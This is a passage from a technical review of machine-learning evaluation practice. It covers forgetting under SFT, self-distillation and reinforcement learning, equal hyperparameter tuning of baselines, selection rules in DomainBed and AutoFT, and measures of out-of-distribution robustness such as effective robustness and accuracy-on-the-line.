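The two papers' results for SDFT differ sharply. On a similar test with news from after the models' training, Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 36.8% with SFT and only 10.3% with SDFT. Model size explains part of the difference. In the chemistry experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, SDFT was worse than SFT with a 3B model but 4 points better with a 7B model and 7 points better with a 14B model. They argue that small models make poor use of the demonstration in the prompt. But SDFT also did worse than SFT on both 8B models in Zhu and colleagues'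 experiments. The amount of data also differed. The news task had only 400 training questions, while the disaster questions came to about five times the length of the articles. If most of the student's early answers are wrong, the teacher's predictions along those answers may not help much.

### Anchors and earlier data

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, tested whether the choice of teacher matters in output distillation. They trained one LoRA adapter on 15 tasks in sequence and saved a copy after each task. A saved copy acted as the teacher during later tasks. The scores are average accuracy at the end of the sequence, over five random seeds.

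| Teacher | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4 |
| Frozen starting model | 65.9 |
| Latest copy | 70.3 |
| Random copy for each batch | 71.5 |
| Copy with the lowest loss on each batch | 71.5 |
| Copy chosen by a similarity score | 72.4 |

Choosing the best teacher for each batch worked no better than choosing one at random. Meng and colleagues conclude that the gain came from having an anchor, a fixed target that limits how far the model can move, rather than from a teacher's particular knowledge.

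That conclusion is slightly too strong. The frozen starting model is also an anchor, but it provided only 7.5 of the 13.1 points gained with a random copy. The copies had learned earlier tasks that the starting model had not, and this probably helped, even though the choice among copies did not. A teacher with a low loss on the current batch also isn't guaranteed to be the most useful one for remembering old tasks. The result may be specific to teachers that are all small modifications of one model, since stronger seeds often beat a self-teacher in the Pythia experiments. Still, a paper that attributes gains to its choice of teacher should include a random teacher for comparison, which takes no more compute to run.

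Mixing in data from earlier tasks is simple but often a strong baseline. On a sequence of eight varied tasks with 50 examples each, a 0.5B Qwen model finished with 26.4% average accuracy after plain SFT. It reached 45.1% when half of the training batches came from earlier tasks, chosen at random. Meng and colleagues' own method, which selects the most relevant earlier data and adds distillation, reached 47.5%.

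Mixing other data into training can improve a model's abilities as well as preserve them. In tests on pairs of tasks, adding examples of one arithmetic task lowered the loss on another by 0.88, while adding science questions instead raised the loss on an arithmetic task by 0.26. Researchers should therefore report exactly which data they mixed in.

### Reinforcement learning and the quality of SFT baselines

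Reinforcement learning (RL) can work without demonstrations. The model generates answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. GRPO, a common variant, compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same problem.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared GRPO and SFT on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in mathematics, chemistry and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and, for each level of accuracy on the new task, identified the models that scored best on six general benchmarks. The GRPO models lost almost nothing on those benchmarks, while the SFT models lost more as their accuracy on the new task increased.

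They explain this by how far training moves the model's answers on the new task, measured as the average of KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the original model and π the trained one. In a small experiment, a network had to name any even digit for a picture of an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one. Suppose that, for an even picture, the original network gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04, so it is right 80% of the time. There are many ways to become 99% accurate:

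| Trained network | Digit 0 | Each other even digit | Each odd digit | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the even digits equal | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| Nearly always answers 0 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 2.09 |

In the digit experiment, RL rewards any even digit as the label for an even picture, so the reward doesn't favour one of them. SFT with the label 0 for all even pictures pushes the network towards a solution further from the starting model. Divergence from the starting model explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language-model runs. When Shenfeld and colleagues built labels that kept this divergence as small as possible, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL.

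The training text therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm, and a comparison with RL should include SFT on the model's own correct answers. These answers may need to be sampled from the current model throughout training. In the chemistry task, training only on correct answers sampled this way preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that Self-SFT, which trains on answers from the starting model, caused significantly more forgetting than RL for a similar gain.

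Demonstrations from another model can cause forgetting for reasons unrelated to their correctness. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves, for a simple linear model, that fitting the style of correct demonstrations can disturb earlier predictions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, which the paper counts as an OOD benchmark. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes that, with suitable data, plain SFT can generalise as well as RL or better.

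Poor tuning may explain much of the remaining difference. According to *Retaining by Doing*, SFT with a low learning rate causes less forgetting but never reaches the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs. But in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated that paper's worst case of forgetting, Llama-3.1-8B trained on the knowledge test MMLU, and found an SFT setting that matched GRPO's accuracy with essentially no forgetting. They reduced the batch size as well as the learning rate. Smaller batches give more updates per epoch, which may be why their model still learned the task.

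Joshi and colleagues also repeated the ToolUse experiment from the SDFT paper. Compared with the SFT setting that did best on ToolUse, a gentler one scored 1.03 points lower on that task, a difference of one question out of 97, but 9.27 points higher on general benchmarks. The SDFT paper had chosen each baseline's settings by accuracy on the new task alone, which would rule out the gentler setting.

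When the model learned chemistry and then tool use, SFT with gentler settings in the second stage preserved its earlier abilities about as well as SDFT. This fits the theory in *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), which finds little difference between self-distillation and SFT in learning a single task. SDFT was less sensitive to its settings, which helps users who can't search for good ones. But it needs about 2.5 times the computation of SFT, so a user could try some different SFT settings with the same computation.

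The criticism applies less directly to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs over many settings instead of one chosen run. But its lowest SFT learning rate for language models was 0.00001 and its smallest batch size was 16, so lower values might still narrow the gap.

### Example: an unseen answer format

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on multiple-choice chemistry questions answered with a letter. The OOD test has new questions on the same material, but requires answers in words inside a JSON record, a structured text format for programs. A new method scores 55% and SFT scores 35%. The new method may have taught the model chemistry that carries over to the new format. Or SFT may have taught the model just as much chemistry, but also the habit of answering with a letter.

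Fine-tuning can make a model worse at following instructions, which can lower its score on a test that requires a particular answer format. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on ToolUse with SFT, its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 53.3% to 40.3%. Its MMLU score fell only from 65.5% to 64.4%. They scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the given options, so the model could not lose points for writing its answer in the wrong form. Meng and colleagues' models scored zero under a strict answer format before any fine-tuning, but those scores are weak evidence of what the models knew.

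The team needs a second score to distinguish between the two explanations. The strict score counts only correct answers in the requested format, while the content score, which a human or another model can assign, counts correct answers in any format. The invented figures below give the strict score first and the content score second, in percent.

| Run | If SFT only lost the format | If the new method transfers more chemistry |
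|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 37 / 38 | 37 / 38 |
| Untouched model with chemistry examples in the prompt | 41 / 41 | 41 / 41 |
| SFT | 35 / 57 | 35 / 37 |
| SFT with a format example in the prompt | 54 / 56 | 36 / 37 |
| SFT with general instructions mixed into training | 54 / 57 | 37 / 38 |
| New method | 55 / 57 | 55 / 57 |

If SFT only lost the format, its content score will match the new method's, and a single format example or some general training data will close the gap in the strict score. If the new method transfers more chemistry, it will also lead on content, and neither remedy will help SFT. The example should come from another subject so that it shows the JSON format without revealing any chemistry.

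If the model had already scored 55% before fine-tuning, the whole margin would come from avoiding the damage done by SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues report an intermediate case. They trained the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions with demonstrations that contained no reasoning. SFT shortened the model's answers and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised it to 43.7%. Of SDFT's 20.2-point margin over SFT, 7.7 points came from avoiding SFT's damage and 12.5 from improving on the original model.

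If the chemistry method passes these tests, the team still has to run self-distillation and RL on the same training questions. If either also reaches about 55%, the transfer is real but does not require the new method's particular ingredient.

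## Tuning every method equally

Several margins in earlier comparisons shrank once someone tuned the baseline. For example, with gentler settings, SFT kept old abilities about as well as SDFT. Tuning means choosing the settings that training doesn't learn, such as the learning rate, the number of epochs or the strength of a penalty. If a team tunes its own method carefully and its baseline hardly at all, the margin partly reflects that difference in tuning.

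### How an untuned baseline creates a margin

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with nine newer variants. One variant, PiSSA, initializes LoRA's two small matrices from the main components of the pretrained weights. In one experiment, they trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics problems at 12 learning rates, with three runs at each rate. The table gives mean accuracy (%) for some of these rates at a batch size of 64.

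| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000063 | 13.23 | 18.11 | +4.88 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | 20.68 | +3.14 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46 | 19.11 | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
| Best rate for each method | 20.46 | 20.68 | +0.22 |

A paper that ran both methods at a learning rate of 0.0002 would report a gain of 3 points for PiSSA, while one that used 0.0011 would report a loss of 4. At each method's best learning rate, PiSSA leads by 0.22 points, well within the standard deviation of almost 0.8 between runs.

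Giving LoRA and PiSSA the same learning rate treats them unequally, because they start from points where the loss curves differently. If the loss is roughly quadratic and λ is its largest curvature in any direction, training is efficient at learning rates between 1/λ and 2/λ and diverges above 2/λ. On a small Qwen model, PiSSA's λ was about ten times LoRA's in the layers that Lee and colleagues examined, and its best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's.

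They also checked 64 papers on LoRA variants. Of these, 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, ran over 3,000 experiments on language and image classification tasks and likewise found that well-tuned LoRA matches or beats most of its variants. Some variants may still improve on LoRA. Lee and colleagues mention that LoRA-One's creators reported a lead of about 2% after a full sweep of learning rates. Lee and colleagues' own experiments measured accuracy on standard benchmarks, not OOD accuracy.

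Fine-tuned CLIP was also a poorly tuned baseline. In *CLIP Itself is a Strong Fine-tuner*, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with common settings and reached 82.3%. Lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00002 raised this to 84.3%. Adding a running average of the weights, lower learning rates for the early layers, shorter training and weaker augmentation raised it to 85.7%. Methods that trained a new model to predict CLIP's features had scored 84.4% to 85.5%, so they had all looked better than fine-tuning CLIP itself. These are ID scores, but ImageNet-RIB's single learning rate distorted OOD margins in the same way.

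### A procedure for equal tuning

The main safeguard is to settle the rules of the search before seeing any results on the OOD test sets.

1. Fix the number of settings that each method may try, and count every run, including early trials that won't appear in the paper.
2. List the range for each setting. If the best result falls at the end of a range, extend the range.
3. State the selection rule, i.e. which data and which score decide between the runs.
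4. Run the search, choose one setting per method, and retrain with that setting on new random seeds.
5. Evaluate the chosen models on the OOD test sets.

The untouched model can go through the OOD tests at the start, because it has no training settings that its scores could influence.

Giving every method the same number of trials puts a method with an extra setting, such as a penalty strength, at some disadvantage, because its trials are spread over more combinations. Giving every method a full grid has the opposite effect, because the method with more settings gets more trials and so more chances to do well. Reporting both the ranges and the number of trials lets readers judge which method had the advantage.

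When computation is limited, most of it should go to tuning the learning rate. Lee and colleagues reached at most 16.1% accuracy with PiSSA when they fixed the learning rate at 0.00002 and changed only the batch size. When they instead fixed the batch size at 16, 64 or 128 and changed the learning rate, they reached about 20.6%.

### The DomainBed study

The best-known application of equal tuning is in domain generalization, where a model trains on data from several sources, called domains, and then classifies data from a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets, and compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training, which pools the data from all training domains. Some of the specialised methods match feature statistics across domains, and one gives more weight to domains with larger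 errors.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* trained models with 20 randomly drawn hyperparameter settings for each method and test domain. It then repeated the study twice with new settings, starting weights and data splits, for a total of 45,900 networks. With settings chosen on held-out data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the best specialised method, CORAL, and 65.5% for the worst.

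Ordinary training also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list for four of the datasets. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. But they used a larger network and stronger data augmentation than most earlier work, and they point out that rival methods might also gain from these. The comparison under equal conditions is therefore stronger evidence. Even in that comparison, one specialised method, Mixup, beat ordinary training by 1.5 points on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects.

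In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study of methods that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. For each method and dataset, they tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, and chose between them using held-out data from the training domains. After training 7,402 networks, they concluded that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ordinary training, but their results are less one-sided than the paper's summary suggests.

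Progress no longer looked steady once every method was tuned equally, but their tables still show some larger gains. In fault diagnosis for motors, the MOOSA method scored 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for ordinary training. In action recognition from kitchen videos with all three input types, the best method led by 5.1 points. MOOSA and two other methods, CMRF and JAT, had higher mean accuracy than ordinary training in all ten comparisons that used several training domains. But four of the eight specialised methods did worse than ordinary training at sentiment analysis, and the method that did best on kitchen videos in two of the four input combinations came last on motors.

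Stronger pretrained models also make the older DomainBed datasets less useful for comparing methods. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear head trained in the ordinary way on frozen features from a large CLIP model scores 98.6% on PACS, the same as the paper's specialised method. With features from a small DINOv2 network, which learned from images without captions, the specialised method leads 89.0% to 87.6%. The tie at 98.6% is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good, because hardly any errors are left to correct.

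### What each selection rule assumes

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They tried three such rules on the same sets of trained models, though the rule that holds out a domain also required extra training runs.

| Data used to choose settings | What this assumes about deployment | Ordinary training (%) | Best specialised method (%) |
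|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ID data | Models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| A held-out shifted domain | The shift in use will resemble the held-out one | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| The test domain | Labelled data from the target will be available | 68.9 | 69.4 |

Tuning hyperparameters on the test domain gives the highest scores but is rarely realistic, because anyone with labelled data from that domain could also train on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report these results only as a reference, and limit each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain.

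The rule for choosing settings can create a large margin by itself. In Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from one domain to another. IRM, a method that looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every domain, scored 51.8% with settings chosen on ID data, and ordinary training scored 52.0%. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM apparently has settings that work, but choosing on ID data doesn't find them. Comparing IRM tuned on the test domain with ordinary training tuned on ID data would give a larger but meaningless margin of 18.2 points.

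In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) offer broader evidence on the other two rules. They fine-tuned over 31,000 networks and evaluated them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. Plain accuracy was the best predictor of OOD accuracy among the measures they could compute on a single ID dataset, but accuracy on other shifted datasets was a better predictor still. On some pairs, models with nearly perfect ID accuracy differed widely in OOD accuracy, so choosing between them by an ID rule would have been almost random.

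In DomainBed, by contrast, choosing models by their accuracy on a held-out shifted domain gave worse results than choosing them on ID data. Ordinary training lost 3.2 points, 2.5 of them because of Colored MNIST, where accuracy on one held-out domain is a poor guide to accuracy on the next. Holding out a domain also means that the models being evaluated are trained on one domain fewer than the final model.

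Wenzel and colleagues never found that higher ID accuracy systematically went with lower OOD accuracy. This may not hold for CLIP, because their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, whereas fine-tuning CLIP often raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. Choosing CLIP's settings by ID accuracy tends to favour those that change the model more. This rule is still fair if every method uses it, but the scores don't show the best OOD accuracy each method could reach.

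### AutoFT: tuning openly on one shift

*AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a held-out shifted dataset to choose how to fine-tune CLIP. It searches for a training loss that combines nine terms, including the ordinary classification loss, FLYP's loss and the distance from the pretrained weights. It also searches over the learning rate, weight decay and random seed. In each of 500 trials, it fine-tunes the model briefly and measures its accuracy on up to 1,000 shifted images. It then does a full-length fine-tuning run with the best settings.

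The shifted images come from ImageNet-C for the ImageNet experiments, and from the official OOD validation sets for iWildCam and FMoW. The final tests use other shifts, so this isn't tuning on the test set. On OOD data, AutoFT beat the best baseline by 1.0 points on ImageNet, 2.7 on iWildCam and 1.0 on FMoW.

The baselines had fewer advantages than AutoFT. On ImageNet, Choi and colleagues tried three learning rates and two values of weight decay for most of them, and chose between these on ID data. In an ablation on iWildCam, AutoFT's OOD score was 38.3 when it used shifted images to choose settings, but only 35.8 when it used ID images. FLYP, which Choi and colleagues tuned on ID data, scored 35.6, so nearly all of AutoFT's margin on iWildCam depends on information that FLYP didn't have.

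The result was different on CIFAR-10. With ID images for selection, AutoFT scored 95.1% on two shifted test sets, compared with 93.6% for full fine-tuning. With four kinds of shifted images, it scored between 94.5% and 95.5%. The shifted data made little difference, so the gain must have come from the new losses or the larger search. A baseline with 500 trials and the same shifted images would separate these explanations, but Choi and colleagues don't include one.

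The number of trials alone can misstate the size of a search. AutoFT's trials last only ten training steps on iWildCam but 100 on ImageNet. At the paper's batch size of 512, 500 ImageNet trials take 50,000 steps, or about 20 passes through the dataset. Choi and colleagues say the search adds no more than 5% to the computation of a standard fine-tuning run on most benchmarks, but ImageNet is very unlikely to be one of them. A paper should therefore report both the number of trials and their total computation.

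### Example: the best of 50 runs against the best of 5

Suppose two methods have the same mean OOD score of 35, and their runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point. This spread is realistic for iWildCam, where Choi and colleagues give a 95% interval of ±1.2 for FLYP's mean over five runs. That interval implies a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.4 points, depending on how they calculated it.

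If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 5 runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above it. Suppose two methods both have a mean OOD score of 35 and a standard deviation of 1 point. A team that ran its own method 50 times and the baseline 5 times, then reported the best score of each, would on average report 37.25 for its own method and 36.16 for the baseline. This gap of about 1.1 points comes entirely from the number of runs. It grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 3 points would give a gap of 3.3.

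Choosing on separate validation data makes the gap smaller. If r is the correlation between validation and OOD scores across runs, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is

r × (2.25 − 1.16) × the standard deviation of the OOD scores.

With r = 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap is about 0.3 points. Retraining the chosen setting on new seeds removes this luck if the average excludes the original run. The 2026 multimodal study averages the winning run with two new ones, so about a third of any luck in the winning run remains.

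In a real search the settings also differ, and more trials can find a setting that is truly better. The comparison is still unfair, because the baseline might also have found a better setting with as many trials. If the team has kept the scores of all 50 runs, it can correct for this without further training. It repeatedly draws 5 runs at random, applies the selection rule to each draw and averages the OOD scores of the selected runs. This average estimates how well the new method would have done with only 5 runs, the number the baseline had.

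### Choices that act as hidden tuning

Some choices never appear in a list of search ranges but affect the margin just as much. Training length is one of them. Oh, Kang and Ryu (2026), in *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models*, trained several leading methods for CLIP on ImageNet for longer than usual. Both ID accuracy and the harmonic mean of ID and OOD accuracy fell as training went on. The harmonic mean is

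2 × ID × OOD / (ID + OOD),

which is low if either accuracy is low. Their own method kept improving on both measures.

Tolerating long training is useful, but it can also produce a false margin. If a team trains every method for as long as its own method needs, the baselines will be past their peak accuracy. Conversely, a method that learns slowly, as EWC did in ImageNet-RIB, may be stopped too early. Teams should choose each method's training length from the same list, using the agreed selection rule. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), the length of training changed which kind of pretraining worked best. Networks pretrained to resist attacks did best after 5 epochs of fine-tuning, while networks with ordinary supervised pretraining did best after 50. That study tuned the settings of every combination, but it tested attacks and synthetic corruptions, not natural shifts.

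Early stopping multiplies the number of models to choose from. If a team saves ten checkpoints in each of 20 runs and picks the one with the highest OOD accuracy, it has evaluated 200 models on the OOD data. For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not allow early stopping when they chose settings on the test domain. Early stopping on ID validation data is fair if every method does it.

Augmentation can account for much of a new method's gain. The method of Oh, Kang and Ryu applies random changes such as rotation to each image and names the change in the text prompt. In their ablation with CLIP ViT-B/32, the average OOD accuracy was 48.9% with random cropping alone. Stronger augmentation raised it to 50.7%, and naming the change raised it to 51.4%. Any baseline could use the stronger augmentation, so only the last 0.7 points come from the new idea. But strong augmentation may also harm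 a baseline. The 2022 study of CLIP fine-tuning got its best results without the augmentations that mix several images, so it's safer to tune augmentation like any other setting.

The head should also be initialized the same way for every method that allows it, since a random head makes full fine-tuning a weaker baseline. Methods that add a penalty need a separate search over its strength. Choi and colleagues tried four strengths for L2-SP.

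### Numbers copied from earlier papers

Few teams can rerun every baseline, and copying a published score is acceptable if the checkpoint, adaptation data, test images, preprocessing and selection rule are all the same. AutoFT appears to copy scores in its main table. Its 30 scores without weight averaging for the zero-shot model, linear probing, full fine-tuning, LP-FT and FLYP match those of Goyal and colleagues to the decimal. The two papers use the same CLIP model and datasets, so the copied scores are reasonable baselines, although they reflect the earlier paper's search budget and selection rule.

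The zero-shot score is the easiest way to detect a mismatch. It involves no training, so a difference of more than rounding error must come from the checkpoint, the class prompts, the preprocessing or the test images. Oh, Kang and Ryu list accuracy after adaptation to several datasets. On ImageNet, Caltech101, Flowers102 and Stanford Cars, all 16 of their scores for trained baselines are identical to those in the AutoFT paper. Their zero-shot scores agree on ImageNet, but on the other three datasets they don't:

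| Dataset | Zero-shot in AutoFT (%) | Zero-shot in Oh, Kang and Ryu (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| Caltech101 | 87.7 | 88.7 |
| Flowers102 | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 64.4 | 64.7 |

The trained baselines were therefore probably copied, while the zero-shot scores came from a different set-up. The agreement on ImageNet suggests that the checkpoint was the same but the prompts or test images differed. A linear probe can help identify the difference, because a head trained from scratch on frozen features doesn't use class prompts. If a team's own probe reproduces the published score but its zero-shot model doesn't, the prompts are the likely cause. If neither does, the preprocessing, test images and checkpoint are worth checking.

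A mismatch between a baseline's published score and its rerun can change which method comes out ahead. On iWildCam, Oh, Kang and Ryu report an ID score of 51.3 for their method and 50.1 for FLYP. Goyal and colleagues had reported 52.2 for FLYP with a CLIP model of the same size, which would turn the new method's 1.2-point lead into a 0.9-point deficit. When a published baseline is stronger than a rerun under the same conditions, the rerun probably needs more tuning, and the paper should at least show both numbers.

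Anyone copying a published average should recalculate it first. AutoFT's main table lists an average OOD accuracy of 58.9% on the ImageNet shifts for L2-SP with weight averaging. The paper's detailed results for the five test sets average 61.4%, and 58.9% is the score on ObjectNet alone. A team that copied the 58.9% figure would overstate its margin over L2-SP by 2.5 points.

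## Measuring the margin

After fair tuning, a comparison comes down to a few percentages, and there are several ways to subtract one from another. The margin used so far is a raw difference:

margin = OOD(new method) − OOD(baseline).

Here OOD(·) is accuracy on a shifted test set. Relative robustness is the same subtraction with the starting model as the baseline. If f is the model before the method and f′ the model after it, then

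τ = OOD(f′) − OOD(f).

ImageNet-RIB's score is this quantity averaged over pairs of datasets.

Both measures ignore ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model with 80% ID and 75% OOD accuracy and another with 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points to the shift, while the first loses only 5. Effective robustness therefore subtracts the OOD accuracy that ordinary models with the same ID accuracy would have:

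ρ = OOD(f) − β(ID(f)), where β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b).

The function logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and expit is its inverse. To find w and b, the experimenter takes a set of reference models trained without any robustness method, converts their ID and OOD accuracies to logits, and fits a straight line to the results.

Suppose the line is logit(predicted OOD) = 0.9 logit(ID) − 0.6. For a model with 80% ID accuracy, logit(0.80) is 1.386, so the right-hand side is 0.648, which corresponds to a predicted OOD accuracy of 65.6%. The table compares two invented models, both adapted from a starting model with 68% OOD accuracy.

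| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy (%) | 80 | 85 |
| OOD accuracy (%) | 70 | 72 |
| OOD accuracy predicted by the line (%) | 65.6 | 72.3 |
| Relative robustness (points) | +2 | +4 |
| Effective robustness (points) | +4.4 | −0.3 |

B is the better model to use on the shifted data, where its accuracy is 2 points higher. But its OOD accuracy is about what any ordinary model with 85% ID accuracy would reach, whereas A's method raised OOD accuracy beyond what its ID accuracy explains.

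| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Raw difference | Which of two models is more accurate on the shifted data? |
| Relative robustness | Did the method help or harm the model it started from? |
| Effective robustness | Is OOD accuracy higher than ID accuracy alone would predict? |

Taori and colleagues say a method should have positive relative and effective robustness, since either measure alone can mislead. They tested networks trained to resist adversarial attacks on short runs of nearly identical video frames, scoring each network on its worst frame. On one such set, these networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the average relative robustness for ResNet-50 models was −8.5. They lost little accuracy between frames because their accuracy was lower to begin with.

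*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) applied the same double requirement to models trained on little data. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, existing methods often met the requirement with the full training set but failed to with about 3,000 or 15,000 images. The exception was WiSE-FT applied to CLIP. Singh and colleagues treat CLIP itself as an intervention, so a relative-robustness figure may include the benefit of switching to CLIP. Readers have to check which starting model the figure is measured against.

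### Why accuracies fall on a line

A measurement of effective robustness is only as reliable as the fitted line it is measured from. Taori and colleagues fitted their lines to 78 ordinary ImageNet models. The share of variation explained (R²) was almost exactly 1 for ImageNet-V2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.83 for a video set whose classes match ImageNet's poorly.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the test to more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers.

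| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training length or amount of training data moved it along the line. A method that only amounts to better training should therefore raise OOD accuracy without adding effective robustness.

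Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Two classes have their centres at μ and −μ, with random noise of size σ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weights θ have length 1 is then correct with probability Φ(θ·μ / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the shift rescales the centres by α, moves them by β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the noise by γ. Substituting these changes gives

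Φ⁻¹(OOD) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID) + (β/γσ) θ·Δ.

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second is the deviation from that line. In d dimensions, θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. With 100,000 dimensions, that is about 0.003. Φ⁻¹, called the probit, has nearly the same shape as the logit, and either scale fits real data well.

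The formula also shows that a model can rise above the line only if θ points partly along Δ. Training on ID data alone does not push θ in that direction, but pretraining on other data might, if that data contains information about the shift.

### Where the line fails

On ImageNet-A, models weaker than the ResNet-50 used to select its photographs score close to chance. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Because a single line doesn't fit both ranges, Taori and colleagues fit two lines that meet at the ResNet-50. Effective robustness on this set therefore depends heavily on where the lines meet.

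Some corruptions also break the linear pattern. When Miller and colleagues added plain Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, as their theory predicts. Camelyon17 showed no precise linear trend. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%, and the spread remained large after averaging ten training runs per model.

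OOD accuracy can even fall as ID accuracy rises. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different seeds, froze their features and retrained the last layer for between 1 and 10 epochs. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The ID differences were small, so they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These classifiers covered a wider range of ID accuracy, and their OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

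Teney and colleagues found such inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets, using only standard training methods. They attribute the patterns to features that predict the label in the ID data but mislead in the OOD data. For example, if cows stand on grass in the ID data and on sand in the OOD data, a model that learns to use the background will improve in ID accuracy but lose OOD accuracy.

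This result conflicts with the large study by Wenzel and colleagues, which found no systematic trade-off. Teney and colleagues argue that the way such studies sample models can hide one. When they kept only their own models trained for 10 epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slopes disappeared into a vertical band, like one that Wenzel and colleagues reported. Teney and colleagues don't claim to know how common inverse patterns are, but a team can't assume that out-of-distribution accuracy will rise with in-distribution accuracy on a new dataset.

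Later work has mostly studied these exceptions. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to make the correlation negative, and they prove a lower bound on OOD error for linear classifiers under such conditions. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) warns that, for models of tabular data, training on uncurated text embeddings can make predictions from such lines spurious. More encouragingly, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) finds that when accuracies follow a line, the rate at which two networks agree tends to follow nearly the same line, so a team can check for a line without labelling the OOD data.

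Anyone reporting effective robustness should plot the reference models and give the R² of the fit. If the fit is poor, the raw difference is the safer measure.

### How fine-tuning uses up effective robustness

Effective robustness also depends on when training stops. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured it after every epoch in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. Their main models were large image networks that Google had pretrained on its JFT collection, which they fine-tuned on ImageNet. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 rose at first, peaked partway through fine-tuning, and was gone by the end. Networks that started from random weights never had any on that test set. The pretrained networks did keep some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

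ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising as effective robustness faded, but OOD accuracy ended up no higher than ID accuracy predicted. Stopping training at the peak of effective robustness would therefore produce a model that is less accurate on both kinds of data. A method that learns slowly can also look robust only because its training stopped early, which is another reason to compare methods at equal ID accuracy.

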